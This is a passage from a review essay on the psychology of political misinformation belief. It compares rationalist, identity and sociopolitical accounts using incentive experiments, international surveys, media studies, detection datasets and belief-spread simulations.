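Political scientists call it cheerleading when people give an answer that supports their side while knowing or suspecting that it is wrong. Researchers usually test for this by paying people for correct answers, so that cheerleading costs them money.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people judged 16 political headlines, including a false one saying that a White House chef had quit because Donald Trump ate only fast food. Half of the participants could earn a dollar for 15 correct answers or 50 cents for 13. They averaged 11.0 correct answers, compared with 10.4 for those who weren't offered money for accuracy. Partisan bias, measured as the number of congenial headlines called true minus the number of uncongenial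 ones, was 31% lower in the group offered money (1.31 compared with 1.91).

Most of the change came from true headlines that participants did not want to believe. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these, and paid participants accepted 52%. When Rathje and colleagues pooled all four experiments, payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines, whichever side the headlines favoured. The Stanford researchers likewise found that people were more prone to disbelieve unwelcome truths than to accept welcome falsehoods.

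Rathje and colleagues conclude that much of the partisan divide comes from a lack of motivation to be accurate. But paying participants could have changed their answers in several ways. It may have stopped them from cheerleading for their party, or made them reconsider claims they had sincerely rejected. They may also have given the answers they expected from a fact-checker instead of the ones they believed.

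To address this last possibility, the researchers told some participants in the fourth experiment that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. They also asked them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback. Acceptance of unwelcome true headlines rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among people who were paid. This is good evidence that payment does not explain the whole effect, although the message alone did not significantly reduce partisan bias overall.

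The result might also fit Pennycook and Rand's account, because paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline and so may have thought harder. But payment mainly increased belief in true headlines, whereas time to think mainly reduced belief in false ones in Bago and colleagues' experiment. Extra time also did not reduce partisan bias in Gawronski and colleagues' experiment. An experiment that varied both payment and thinking time would help show whether payment works by making people think harder.

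Rathje and colleagues also tested the other side of the identity model. In their second experiment, with 998 people, some participants could earn up to a dollar by identifying headlines that members of their own party would like. Others were paid for accuracy, for both tasks, or not at all. The table shows how many more true headlines than false ones each group accepted, out of eight true and eight false.

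| | Not paid for accuracy | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not paid for spotting party appeal | 2.02 | 3.01 |
| Paid for spotting party appeal | 1.78 | 2.42 |

Thinking about what their party would like made people worse overall at telling true news from false, although the drop from 2.02 to 1.78 was too small to be reliable by itself. It also made them more willing to share news that suited their politics, whether true or false. But it did not detectably increase partisan bias in what they believed, although the identity model predicts that it would. This is a weak test, because a person can predict what her party will like without wanting its approval.

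The researchers also report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals, but this figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Unpaid conservatives answered 9.3 headlines correctly and unpaid liberals 10.9, while paid conservatives answered 10.1. Liberals also improve when they are paid, and a rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that paying both groups would narrow the gap by only about a fifth.

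### Familiar claims and new ones

People may already know, or half know, whether a headline from the news is true. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, therefore wrote 20 short statements based on politically sensitive findings from academic journals, which participants were unlikely to have seen. They reversed half to make them false. In their first study, 350 Americans received either a flat fee or a fee plus a bonus that rose by ten cents for each correct answer and fell by ten cents for each wrong one. The second study had 402 participants and used $1.50 instead of ten cents. The table shows the percentage of statements that participants called true.

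| | Study 1, flat fee | Study 1, 10 cents an answer | Study 2, flat fee | Study 2, $1.50 an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 68.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Uncongenial, true | 40.0 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| Congenial, false | 52.1 | 41.8 | 51.2 | 44.8 |
| Uncongenial, false | 26.2 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Payment reduced the gap between congenial and uncongenial statements by about 34% in the first study and 22% in the second, so most of it remained. Raising the stakes fifteenfold in the second study did not reduce the gap further, but that study also used a different recruitment platform, so the comparison is less exact. The remaining bias cost the better-paid participants an average of $7.20.

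Perhaps participants didn't know whether many of the statements were true and used their politics to decide. In a third study by Stein and colleagues, with 592 people, participants neither gained nor lost anything by calling a statement false. The consequences of calling it true differed across three groups.

| | Gain if the statement was true | Loss if it was false | Worth calling true if it seems more likely than |
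|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to say "true" | $1.50 | $0.50 | 25% |
| Neutral | $1.50 | $1.50 | 50% |
| Discouraged from saying "true" | $0.50 | $1.50 | 75% |

Much of the gap remained in the third group, where answering on a hunch was no longer worthwhile. It should have nearly disappeared if partisans were only breaking ties, so Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their partisan answers. Some tie-breaking probably did occur, though, because the gap shrank most in that group, by 39% for true statements and 44% for false ones.

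Stein and colleagues explain why people might respond differently to known and new claims. A person who has seen a fact-check, or who knows the official unemployment figure, can give an answer that is loyal to her group even though she knows it is wrong. Payment gives her a reason to use what she knows. She has no such knowledge of a new claim, so she has to rely on related beliefs and sources she trusts. If those favor one side, her honest best guess will too.

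This is a sensible argument, but the two sets of experiments don't support it as clearly as their titles suggest. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between congenial and uncongenial headlines was about 24 percentage points without payment and 16 with it. In Stein and colleagues' first study, the gap was about 27 points without payment and 18 with it. Payment therefore reduced the gap by roughly a third in both studies. One research team emphasised this reduction, while the other emphasised the gap that remained.

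Stein and colleagues' participants believed fewer congenial falsehoods when they were paid, but Rathje and colleagues' participants did not, and it isn't obvious why. Stein and colleagues used only new claims, and a proper test would give the same people both new and old ones. The Stein study's answer key is also open to question, because a published finding can go out of date. One of its statements, about a decline in the number of undocumented migrants, had been true some years earlier. This doesn't affect the study's measure of the partisan gap, which depends only on how differently people treat congenial and uncongenial statements.

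People who give the same answer when paid to be correct probably believe it, but sincere beliefs can still be motivated. Kahan did not assume that people knowingly choose the answer that suits their group, and someone who doesn't realise that her loyalties affect her judgment cannot correct for them, even when paid. Payment doesn't remove the effect of repetition on belief either, and that effect does not involve group loyalty. The two thirds of the gap that remain could therefore come from prior beliefs, unconscious motives or both. The third that disappears is no easier to interpret, because payment may change sincere judgments as well as stop insincere answers.

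### Consequences for the three accounts

Most experiments still suggest that reflective people are better at telling true news from false, which is Pennycook and Rand's main claim about discernment, although the Argentine study did not. Pennycook and Rand's explanation of why partisans believe different things is harder to defend. Prior beliefs could have explained the whole difference until Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski produced a bias in people whose prior beliefs did not differ. Prior beliefs may still explain most of the difference in politics, but Pennycook and Rand would need evidence of how much they explain.

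Clear evidence supports the identity model's claim that taking sides can change what people believe, but less is known about how this happens. Threatening people's self-image did not make them more biased, and neither did paying them to think about what their party would like. Testing the model also requires an independent measure of how much a person values accuracy and belonging at a given moment. Without one, its supporters can explain any answer afterwards by saying that one goal outweighed the other. Rabb's use of worldview risks the same circularity.

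The finding that best supports Rabb is that partisans give different answers about claims they have never seen, even when they are rewarded for honesty. People who reason from different pictures of society would do the same. The team experiment is harder for his account to explain. Participants had no ideology, news diet or history of manipulation that would favour Spain over Greece, but they still treated the evidence unequally. Some of the error must therefore arise in how people judge claims, even when nobody has distorted their view of the world. This counts against Rabb's description of the disinformed as reasoning rationally from false premises, though it does not refute his account, which includes group loyalty.

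The team experiment also leaves much of his question unanswered. The researchers decided which statements would favour Spain and which would favour Greece. In politics, somebody has to make a question about vaccines or the climate a test of loyalty before loyalty can affect the answer, and the psychology of teams cannot explain why this happens to some questions and not others.

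## Emotion, social position and political worldview

Sociopolitical theorists trace many political beliefs to people's fears, their experiences and the media they rely on. Headline experiments seldom examine these influences, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, ethnography and studies of the news industry. This evidence covers more of ordinary life than the experiments do, but it is usually weaker on cause and effect.

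### Emotion

Strong feelings might mislead people in the same way as a careless first hunch. Martel and colleagues tested this by asking 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, and then how accurate 20 political headlines were. For nearly every emotion, including excitement, pride, fear and hostility, people who felt it more strongly rated fake headlines, but not real ones, as more accurate. Feeling interested, alert, determined or attentive was linked only weakly or not at all to belief in fake headlines, but those feelings are closer to concentration than to emotion.

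The differences were fairly large. On a four-point scale, people with the strongest negative feelings rated fake headlines about 1.45 points above the minimum, compared with 0.50 for those with the weakest. Hostile and nervous participants responded in much the same way, which conflicts with Brian Weeks's theory that anger makes people accept falsehoods that suit their politics while anxiety makes them accept falsehoods that don't.

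In four further experiments with 3,884 people, the researchers told some participants to rely on emotion and others on reason. The emotion instruction raised ratings of fake headlines from 1.20 to 1.32 points above the minimum of a six-point scale, and had no reliable effect on ratings of real ones. The reason instruction had no effect compared with no instruction, perhaps because people already thought they were relying mostly on reason.

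This effect is small and may not be general. The overall effect on discernment fell just short of statistical significance. The fourth experiment, which recruited 1,175 people from a different and probably more representative platform, found essentially no effect, although its participants followed the instructions less closely. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

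These studies also leave out what a person might gain emotionally from a belief. Fear might make someone careless, but a false story might also relieve the fear by giving the person someone to blame. The psychologist John Jost and colleagues developed a theory of how beliefs relieve unpleasant feelings, called system justification. On this theory, people want to see their society as fair and legitimate because doubting it is unsettling, so they may defend it even when it treats them badly.

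Szebeni, Lönnqvist and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2021), in *Social Psychological Predictors of Belief in Fake News*, tested this and several other explanations in Hungary. In spring 2019, 295 people rated 18 pro-government, pro-opposition and non-political news items, half of them false. People who saw Hungarian society as fair were more likely to believe pro-government items, whether true or false, even after controlling for satisfaction with the government. But perceived fairness and satisfaction with the government correlated at 0.81, so the two scales were close to measuring the same thing. People may deny that Hungarian society "needs to be radically restructured" because they like the government, not because they are looking for comfort.

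The experiments on self-image and managing emotion described earlier gave the idea little support. But neither made people feel that their group was losing status or that their society was under threat, which are the feelings that matter most in Jost's theory.

### Social position and experience

A false claim can also seem plausible to people because it resembles something that has happened to them or to others like them. *Why Do People Share Fake News?* (Marwick, 2018) criticises the popular idea that media messages work like a "magic bullet", affecting everyone in the same way. Communication researchers abandoned it decades ago, after studies failed to find consistent effects, but Marwick thinks it survives in stories about voters duped by Facebook.

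Marwick proposes a "sociotechnical" model with three parts. The first is people, who interpret messages using their social position, identity and the ideas available to them. The second is the messages, including their recurring themes and the agendas behind them. The third is what people think a platform is for. For example, an American teenager might post carefully edited photos on Instagram and silly ones on Snapchat, though nothing technical prevents her from doing the reverse.

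One of Marwick's examples is an image that a neo-Nazi account tweeted in January 2018. It showed 33 Fox News employees, nearly all labelled as Jewish or married to Jews, and compared the proportion of Jewish staff with that in the US population. Two readers could agree on every fact in it and still disagree about what it meant. An antisemite would see evidence of a plot to control the media, while most other people would see only the bigotry of whoever made it.

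The model is more useful as a list of things to study than as a theory, because it doesn't predict who will believe what or show which of its three parts matters most. It is also mainly about sharing, and people share things they don't believe. Marwick expects ethnographers to fill in the details by watching how particular groups use media and listening to how they explain it. An early example is Janice Radway's study of lower-middle-class women who read romance novels. Many had not found emotional fulfilment in their own relationships, and they kept their belief in traditional roles partly by reading about heroines who had.

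Marwick and William Partin took a similar approach to QAnon in 2020. Followers pored over cryptic posts from an anonymous figure called Q and searched for evidence that would explain them. Rabb relied on this study to defend QAnon followers against the charge of laziness. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi similarly found that some more conventional conservatives read political speeches much as a Bible study group reads scripture, going back to the original text because they don't trust journalists to summarise it. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the 2018 article, Marwick concludes that media literacy lessons don't work, because conservatives already read closely and check sources.

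That conclusion goes too far. Reading the full text of a speech shows what a politician said, but not whether it was true, and a good course would teach people to check both. Ethnographers also tend to study unusually active people. The QAnon followers who spent their evenings on research may have had little in common with those who saw a post and vaguely agreed with it. But the studies are good evidence that not everyone who believes such claims is too lazy to look into them.

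Some groups have good historical reasons for distrust. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Officials told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker compared Black men with other groups before and after newspapers exposed the study in 1972. Older Black men, especially those closer to Tuskegee, became more distrustful of doctors and used medical care less. The researchers estimate that the revelation reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half.

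A Black patient who knows this history has some reason to take seriously a rumour that a new vaccine is a secret experiment, and to give less weight to an official denial, since officials denied it last time. The rumour may still be false and dangerous to believe, but more careful thinking would not necessarily lead the patient to reject it.

The cause of the distrust is disputed even in this case. When Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist surveyed people in Baltimore in 2005, Black respondents trusted medical care less than white respondents did, but knowing about Tuskegee did not explain the difference. How doctors have treated people and their relatives may matter more than any single scandal.

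### Ukraine, Hungary and Italy

Most studies of partisan belief compare American Democrats with Republicans, so their results could depend on that rivalry. *Information battleground* (Mazepus, Osmudsen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,615 urban Ukrainians in December 2020, fourteen months before Russia's full-scale invasion. Participants first rated how strongly they agreed that what is good for Russia is bad for Ukraine. They then read three invented headlines, one each about a foreign power testing COVID-19 vaccines on poor villagers, letting employers fire migrant workers and funding violent street gangs. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that blamed Russia, the European Union or Tanzania. In the Tanzanian version, the victims were Congolese.

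On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the anti-Russian stories rose from about 0.23 among people who saw the least conflict with Russia to 0.56 among those who saw the most. Belief in the same stories about the EU fell by about 0.15. Belief in the Tanzanian stories stayed at around 0.40 regardless of how much conflict people saw, so those who saw more conflict were not simply more gullible.

Mazepus and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, but the results can be explained without it. Someone who thinks that Russia gains when Ukraine loses has good reason to expect Russia to harm Ukrainians, whether or not they want the story to be true. The researchers varied who the stories blamed, but they only measured how much conflict people saw. They report that the results held after they controlled for national identity, but that control is weak because they modelled feeling Russian or Ukrainian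 as having the same effect on belief in all three versions of the stories. People who feel Russian would presumably doubt the anti-Russian version most.

In Hungary in 2019, the main political divide was between supporters and opponents of the government. The opposition ranged from socialists to the far-right party Jobbik, so taking a side depended much less on ideology than it does in the United States. Szebeni and colleagues found that people still believed news that suited their side, whether it was true or false. Conspiracy mentality was the only trait linked to belief in all three kinds of false news, with correlations of 0.22 for anti-government stories, 0.27 for pro-government stories and 0.29 for non-political ones. For true news, its correlations were all below 0.10.

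This agrees with Hubeny and colleagues' American finding that people with a conspiracy mentality were worse at telling true from false political claims but no more partisan. But the Hungarian study recruited volunteers through social media and used only three items of each kind. The questionnaire is also open to doubt, because Hungarians who agree that politicians hide their true motives may simply be well informed. Staff at the country's state broadcaster have admitted inventing stories about immigration.

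The largest and most recent of the three studies, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,025 Italians in summer 2024. Each person sorted six headlines into real and fake. Average accuracy was 73% for headlines about the war in Ukraine, 70% for climate change and 67% for vaccination. The study also measured science-related populism, the view that academic elites are untrustworthy and that ordinary people's common sense is a better guide to the truth.

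| Characteristic | Link with sorting headlines correctly |
|---|---|
| Science-related populism | −0.22 |
| Right-wing orientation | −0.16 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.05 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying effortful thinking) | +0.07 |
| Need for closure (wanting definite answers) | +0.10 |
| Education | +0.01 (uncertain) |

Each figure is the change, in standard deviations, when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The strongest link is modest, at about 0.3 fewer correct answers out of six. The model, including the effects of topic, accounted for 13% of the differences between people.

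Distrust of scientists was a better predictor than political orientation or enjoyment of thinking. It predicted mistakes about the war in Ukraine about as well as mistakes about climate and vaccines, so the scale may measure a wider distrust of official sources. That could also explain why conspiracy mentality mattered so little in Italy. Conspiracy mentality had a correlation of 0.45 with science-related populism, which the Hungarian study did not measure.

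Participants with a greater need for closure, meaning a stronger desire for definite answers, did slightly better, which counts against the idea that people believe falsehoods to escape uncertainty. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that the task made these participants anxious about getting answers wrong. However, the advantage appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other traits, and the simple correlation was very close to zero.

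These findings do not establish that distrust causes errors, since someone who has already accepted a false story about vaccines has a reason to distrust the scientists who deny it. The link with right-wing orientation may also depend partly on which false headlines the researchers chose, as it does in American studies.

### A market for rationalisations

People who share a distrust or a loyalty are also a potential market for reasons that support it. *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) starts from the fact that people cannot believe something just by choosing to. No amount of money would make a person believe that the moon is made of cheese. Even people who badly want to believe something need reasons that seem good enough, which Williams calls rationalisations. Someone in denial about a drug problem has to come up with these alone, but when millions of people want to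 believe that their nation is just or that the other party is dangerous, somebody can make a living by supplying rationalisations.

Williams describes a market in justifications for popular beliefs. Newspapers, pundits and YouTubers supply the justifications, and their customers reward them with subscriptions, attention or admiration. Demand rises when a popular belief comes under attack, so new evidence of a country's past crimes makes patriotic historians more sought after. The market can work without cynicism because the customers think they are getting information and the producers may think they are providing it.

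The product doesn't have to be false either. Williams compares skilled producers to defence lawyers, who can't ignore the facts but choose and arrange them to suit a client. Puglisi and Snyder found, for example, that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while those with mainly Republican readers gave more to Democratic scandals. A reader of such a newspaper could get a badly distorted picture without seeing a false sentence. This may be how people become misinformed even though outright falsehoods are a small part of what most of them read.

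People could also choose like-minded outlets because they honestly find them more reliable, as Williams recognises. He gives several reasons for thinking that more is going on:

- **Avoiding the other side.** Frimer and colleagues found that people would give up money to avoid hearing the other side's arguments. But someone who expects those arguments to be worthless might pay to be spared the irritation.
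- **Changing positions.** Republican voters largely accepted Donald Trump's reversals on trade and foreign policy, while conservative media kept presenting Democrats as a threat. This suggests that the audience cared more about the threat than about any particular policy. It could also mean that voters were learning from a leader they trusted.
- **Surviving correction.** Nyhan and colleagues found that partisans who accepted a fact-check of a claim that favoured their side did not support that side any less. But one false claim may be a small part of anyone's reasons for supporting a party.

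Williams calls the theory speculative, and it is best read that way. It is also in tension with Rabb's theory, in which people want the truth and reason soundly from a distorted picture of society. In Williams's theory, people want a particular conclusion and look for reasons to hold it. The Tuskegee case fits Rabb's theory much better, because a patient who fears a medical experiment would presumably be glad to learn that the fear was unfounded.

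### Elites and mass media

In Williams's theory, the powerful have limited influence because they can sell only what audiences already want. His best evidence is a study of American newspapers by Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that a paper's political slant followed the politics of its readers. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for readers and geography, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two papers chosen at random.

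Benkler, Faris and Roberts put more emphasis on those who supply disinformation. In *Network Propaganda* (2018), they traced how millions of stories spread through links and social media during and after the 2016 US election. They found that conservative outlets formed a largely separate system that was much more prone to falsehood than the rest of the media. Fox News, talk radio and leading politicians were among its most influential voices. Prominent figures also encouraged audiences to distrust anyone who might correct them, as when the radio host Rush Limbaugh called government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit".

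If that kind of message works, media and politicians produce some of the distrust of experts. This would help explain the Italian results, although Bertolotti and colleagues did not study where their participants' distrust came from. It would also make demand and supply hard to separate, since an outlet that makes its audience more hostile creates demand for its next story. Williams accepts that this happens, but argues that polarisation mostly came first and partisan media followed.

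Maps of links and shares show where stories travelled but don't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. DellaVigna and Kaplan came closer to measuring that by comparing American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not. The channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote there by an estimated 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Audience demand cannot easily explain this, because the two groups of towns had voted similarly beforehand. However, the study measured votes, and people can change their vote without coming to believe anything false.

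In Hungary, supply depends heavily on political control. In 2018, owners friendly to the government transferred more than 470 media outlets to a single foundation, and state advertising helps keep favoured outlets in business. Williams sets such cases aside, mentioning only in a footnote that an authoritarian ruler could act as a single very rich customer. This is a serious gap if the theory is to cover disinformation, much of which governments pay for. But controlling the media doesn't guarantee persuading people. Participants in the Hungarian survey rated their satisfaction with the government and the country's democracy at only about 3.5 out of 10, close to the figure in a nationally representative survey.

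### What would count against the account

Explanations based on worldview already risk being circular, and adding emotional needs and media influence increases that risk. If a story doesn't fit a person's worldview, a theorist can still say that it meets an emotional need or that a powerful outlet promoted it. To avoid this, researchers have to decide in advance which explanation applies and what it predicts.

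Some studies already test predictions that could fail. Mazepus and colleagues measured perceived conflict before participants saw any headlines, and predicted that belief would rise for one target, fall for another and stay flat for the third. But their question about Russia was very close in content to the stories about Russia, which weakens the test. Measuring worldview months earlier, without mentioning the countries or topics in the stories, would be a harder test.

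Ethnographers might reply that they want to understand what a belief means to the people who hold it, not to make predictions, and that a questionnaire written by outsiders can easily miss that meaning. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't support claims about what causes belief or how common a pattern is. Tripodi can show that some conservatives check sources carefully, but we would need a survey to learn whether most people who believe false stories do.

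The account would be weakened if an independent measure of worldview predicted which new falsehoods people accept no better than party affiliation and truth discernment do. It would also be weakened if people assigned to different news sources for several months still trusted the same people and believed the same things. The part about emotional needs would fail if relieving a fear, such as that of losing a job, left belief in the scapegoat story unchanged. If people with opposing worldviews came to agree when given more time to think, Pennycook and Rand would be right about the main cause. So far that hasn't happened, since extra time did not narrow the partisan gap in Bago and colleagues' experiment.

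## What each account tells researchers to study

Researchers have run few tests that could decide between these accounts, partly because they have rarely collected the necessary data. Those who favor the rationalist account, that people fail to notice falsehoods, measure how often people can tell true claims from false ones. Testing the sociopolitical account, that people accept whatever fits their picture of society, also requires data on what that picture is, which a set of headlines labeled "true" or "false" doesn't include.

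### True-or-false data

Computer scientists use datasets of labelled claims to train classifiers, programs that learn to predict whether a new claim is true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 of these datasets, with about 121 million entries. It converts their labels to true, false, mixed and unknown so that they can be compared, and counts mostly true claims as true.

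A classifier can score well on misinformation datasets without learning anything about truth. Thibault and colleagues excluded words such as "the" and trained a simple program on only the 40 most common remaining words in each dataset. In 12 datasets, those words alone predicted the labels suspiciously well. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false", with some exceptions for Donald Trump, while tweets containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled "true". A classifier trained on these tweets might flag ordinary political talk. Headline experiments that display outlet names have a similar weakness.

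Many claims are also too vague for anyone to label. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and all concluded that at least half could not be settled without searching for more information. Even with a web search, most datasets failed the fairly lenient standard of having three quarters of their claims be checkable.

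This gives some support to Rabb's complaint that researchers ignore context. But a rationalist can fix much of the problem by adding dates, speakers and surrounding text, while still asking only whether the claim is true.

### Coding ideology and trust

Rabb wants researchers to also label a message's ideology, targets, trust cues and potential benefits to its producer. They would then measure readers' ideologies and which figures they trust, and test whether a match between message and reader predicts belief. For example, he expects a story that presents carbon taxes as the solution to climate change to be more convincing to people who favour market solutions than to people who look to government. But a carbon tax is also a government intervention, so coders might disagree about which ideology the story expresses.

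Rabb also calls for datasets on disinformation by companies and the US government. In 2018 Twitter released data on accounts that had allegedly tried to influence politics, which he says came only from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Researchers can use that release to study foreign campaigns, but not campaigns like those American businesses ran in the early twentieth century, which portrayed labour unions as fronts for foreign communists. A corporate dataset would be harder to build, because researchers would have to show that a company meant to mislead people, and the best evidence is often in its private files.

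Rabb, Nadgir and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs*, tried a version of this approach on American news from April to June 2020. People recruited on a university campus read single paragraphs and looked for 14 attitudes taken from a psychological questionnaire, such as the belief that masks are effective. For each attitude, they recorded whether the paragraph expressed it, expressed its opposite or did neither. The researchers then calculated a score from 0 (against masks) to 1 (in favour):

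score = (0.5 + pro-mask codes) / (1 + pro-mask codes + anti-mask codes)

Coders showed low agreement on just over half of the paragraphs that several people had coded. The researchers dropped these paragraphs and kept 181 of the 297 that had been coded.

Some of the codes that were kept were also doubtful. In one paragraph, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked how the public could be confident in health officials "if things keep changing". The paragraph received one pro-mask code and one anti-mask code, so its score was 1.5/3, or neutral. A paragraph that expressed no attitude would have had the same score. Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that Ingraham's paragraph clearly cast doubt on the officials, but none of the 14 attitudes concerned trust in officials. Another paragraph, a quotation from Governor Andrew Cuomo, scored 0.94 in favour of masks, although Ingraham went on to criticise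 him. The coders could not take her criticism into account because they saw each paragraph separately.

### One sentence under both schemes

If a politician used Rabb's example, "Muslims are among us", to frighten voters, the two schemes would treat it roughly like this:

| | True-or-false scheme | Sociopolitical scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Label | True | Presents Muslims as outsiders and a threat |
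| What the coder needs to know | Whether Muslims live in the country | Who is speaking, to whom, and what else they have said |
| A reader who calls it true | Has judged correctly | May share the speaker's hostility or may only be agreeing with a fact |
| What the scheme misses | The attempt to frighten people | Whether the campaign's factual claims are accurate |

A coder can't assign the sociopolitical label from the words alone, because a school might use the same sentence in a leaflet reminding teachers that some pupils will be fasting for Ramadan. If the politician went on to give a figure for crimes committed by Muslims, a coder looking only for hostility would give the same label whether the figure was right or invented. Researchers who want to know whether a statement is hostile and whether it is accurate need a separate label for each.

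Rabb also wants to judge whether language is "oppressive", but it is unclear who should decide. Suppose a politician says "Billionaires are among us" in the same menacing tone. This also divides people into "us" and "them", but some coders would say it can't be oppressive because billionaires have so much power, while others would call it an attack on a minority. Coders' answers would probably depend on their politics, which is awkward for a scheme meant to explain political belief. Fact-checkers have disputes too, but they can usually say what evidence would settle them.

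Researchers could partly solve this problem by separating description from evaluation. Coders with different politics could probably agree that a message describes a group as dangerous, even if they disagreed about whether it was oppressive. Researchers could also report how coders from each party, and from the group in question, labelled a message, because a majority vote would hide those differences.

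### Fitting theories to individual answers

Researchers can also turn each theory into a formula and test how well it predicts a particular person's answers. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* (Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni, 2022) did this with data from 3,794 Americans in three earlier experiments, including the two in *Lazy, not biased*.

Their classical reasoning model estimates the chance that someone will accept a headline as

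a + b × reflection score

with one pair of values for true headlines and another for false ones. Their motivated reasoning model uses the same formula but has separate values for congenial and uncongenial headlines, and gives neutral headlines a 50% chance. A third model, based on the work of Van Bavel and colleagues, combines the headline's truth, its familiarity, its political slant and whether it suits the reader's side. The table shows the share of answers that each model matched for the typical participant.

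| Model | *Lazy, not biased* data | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Van Bavel model | 83% | 86% |
| Classical reasoning plus response time | 75% | 81% |
| Accept headlines above a certain familiarity | 75% | 74% |
| Assume every answer is correct | 71% | 79% |
| Classical reasoning | 65% | 71% |
| Assume every headline is rejected | 60% | 57% |
| Motivated reasoning | 55% | 59% |

The classical reasoning model appears to perform much better than the motivated reasoning model, but it had a large advantage. Like the Van Bavel model, it used information about which headlines were true, and the motivated reasoning model did not. This information helps a great deal because people judge most headlines correctly.

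The Van Bavel model also had an advantage because it had eight adjustable values for each person, while the basic classical and motivated models used one set of four values for everybody. Each person had answered only 24 to 36 questions, and Borukhson and colleagues tested the Van Bavel model on the same answers they had used to set its values.

The scoring also penalised models that gave probabilities. If a model correctly estimates that someone has a 75% chance of accepting a headline, and answers "accept" 75% of the time, it will match the person only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). This may partly explain why the classical model did worse than assuming that everyone answers correctly.

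The familiarity model may be the most impressive of the group, because it matched about three quarters of the answers with only one adjustable value per person and no information about truth. Borukhson and colleagues also chose the best model for each person, which matched 80% and 86% of answers even without the Van Bavel model. They take this as a hint that people use different strategies, but acknowledge that choosing among several models was bound to improve the score.

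For a fairer comparison, researchers would give every model the same information and a similar number of adjustable values, then test each model on headlines they hadn't used to fit it. Borukhson and colleagues didn't split their data this way because each person gave so few answers. Each participant would probably need to judge at least a hundred headlines.

### Simulating how beliefs spread

None of these formulas covers what happens when people pass claims on to each other. Researchers study this with agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many people, called agents, who follow simple rules. Under one such rule, simple contagion, every contact with a believer gives an agent the same chance of adopting the belief, whatever the agent already thinks.

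Rabb, Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive cascades*, made that chance depend on the agent's existing belief. They gave 500 agents a belief between 0 (strong disbelief) and 6 (strong belief) in a claim such as "COVID is a hoax". A simulated media outlet sent out messages on the same scale. An agent with belief b adopts a message of strength m with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(4 × (|b − m| − 2)))

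and then passes the message to its neighbours. The 2 sets the distance at which the agent is equally likely to accept or reject a message, and the 4 makes the probability fall steeply around that point.

| Distance between belief and message | Cognitive cascade | Simple contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 4 or more | under 0.1% | 15% |

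After ten separate exposures, any agent in the simple model has an 80% chance of having adopted the belief. In the cascade model, the chance is about 17% for an agent three steps away and roughly one in a million for an agent six steps away.

In one simulation, the outlet broadcast strong belief for the first half and strong disbelief for the second. Under simple contagion, the agents adopted whatever the outlet was broadcasting. Under the cascade rule, agents who leaned towards belief, and some undecided ones, became strong believers and stayed that way after the message changed. To move everyone to disbelief, the outlet had to change its message one step at a time. Lasting disagreement in this model doesn't require echo chambers, because the pattern was similar in four kinds of network, including one where agents were connected mostly to others who agreed with them.

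However, the simulation is not evidence that people behave this way. Rabb and colleagues tried several rules and settings, including "gullible" agents who believed everything, and chose the "stubborn" version because it produced the behaviour they were looking for. Gradual persuasion also succeeds because of the rule, which makes agents nearly always accept a message one step away. People are sometimes less stubborn than these agents, since even unwelcome information persuaded partisans in the survey experiments described earlier.

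The rule also fits every account of why people reject distant claims. People might find the claim implausible, distrust the outlet or want to protect their side. Because no message in the model is true or false, the model can't represent truth discernment. The model would be more informative if researchers first measured how real people respond to messages at different distances, then used those results to predict opinion polls they had not yet seen.

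The mask study tried to link a simulation to real polling. Each pro-mask article raised support for masks among the outlet's audience by one percentage point, and each anti-mask article lowered it by one. The resulting lines looked roughly like those in a Gallup poll. But the simulation started from Gallup's figures of 65% for audiences of Democratic-leaning media and 43% for audiences of Republican-leaning media, so most of the partisan gap was there from the beginning. Rabb and colleagues also counted the lines as matching whenever they moved in the same direction or changed at nearly the same rate, so a simulation in which nobody changed their mind would have matched the poll on every day when the poll barely changed.

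### Behaviour, and countries other than the United States

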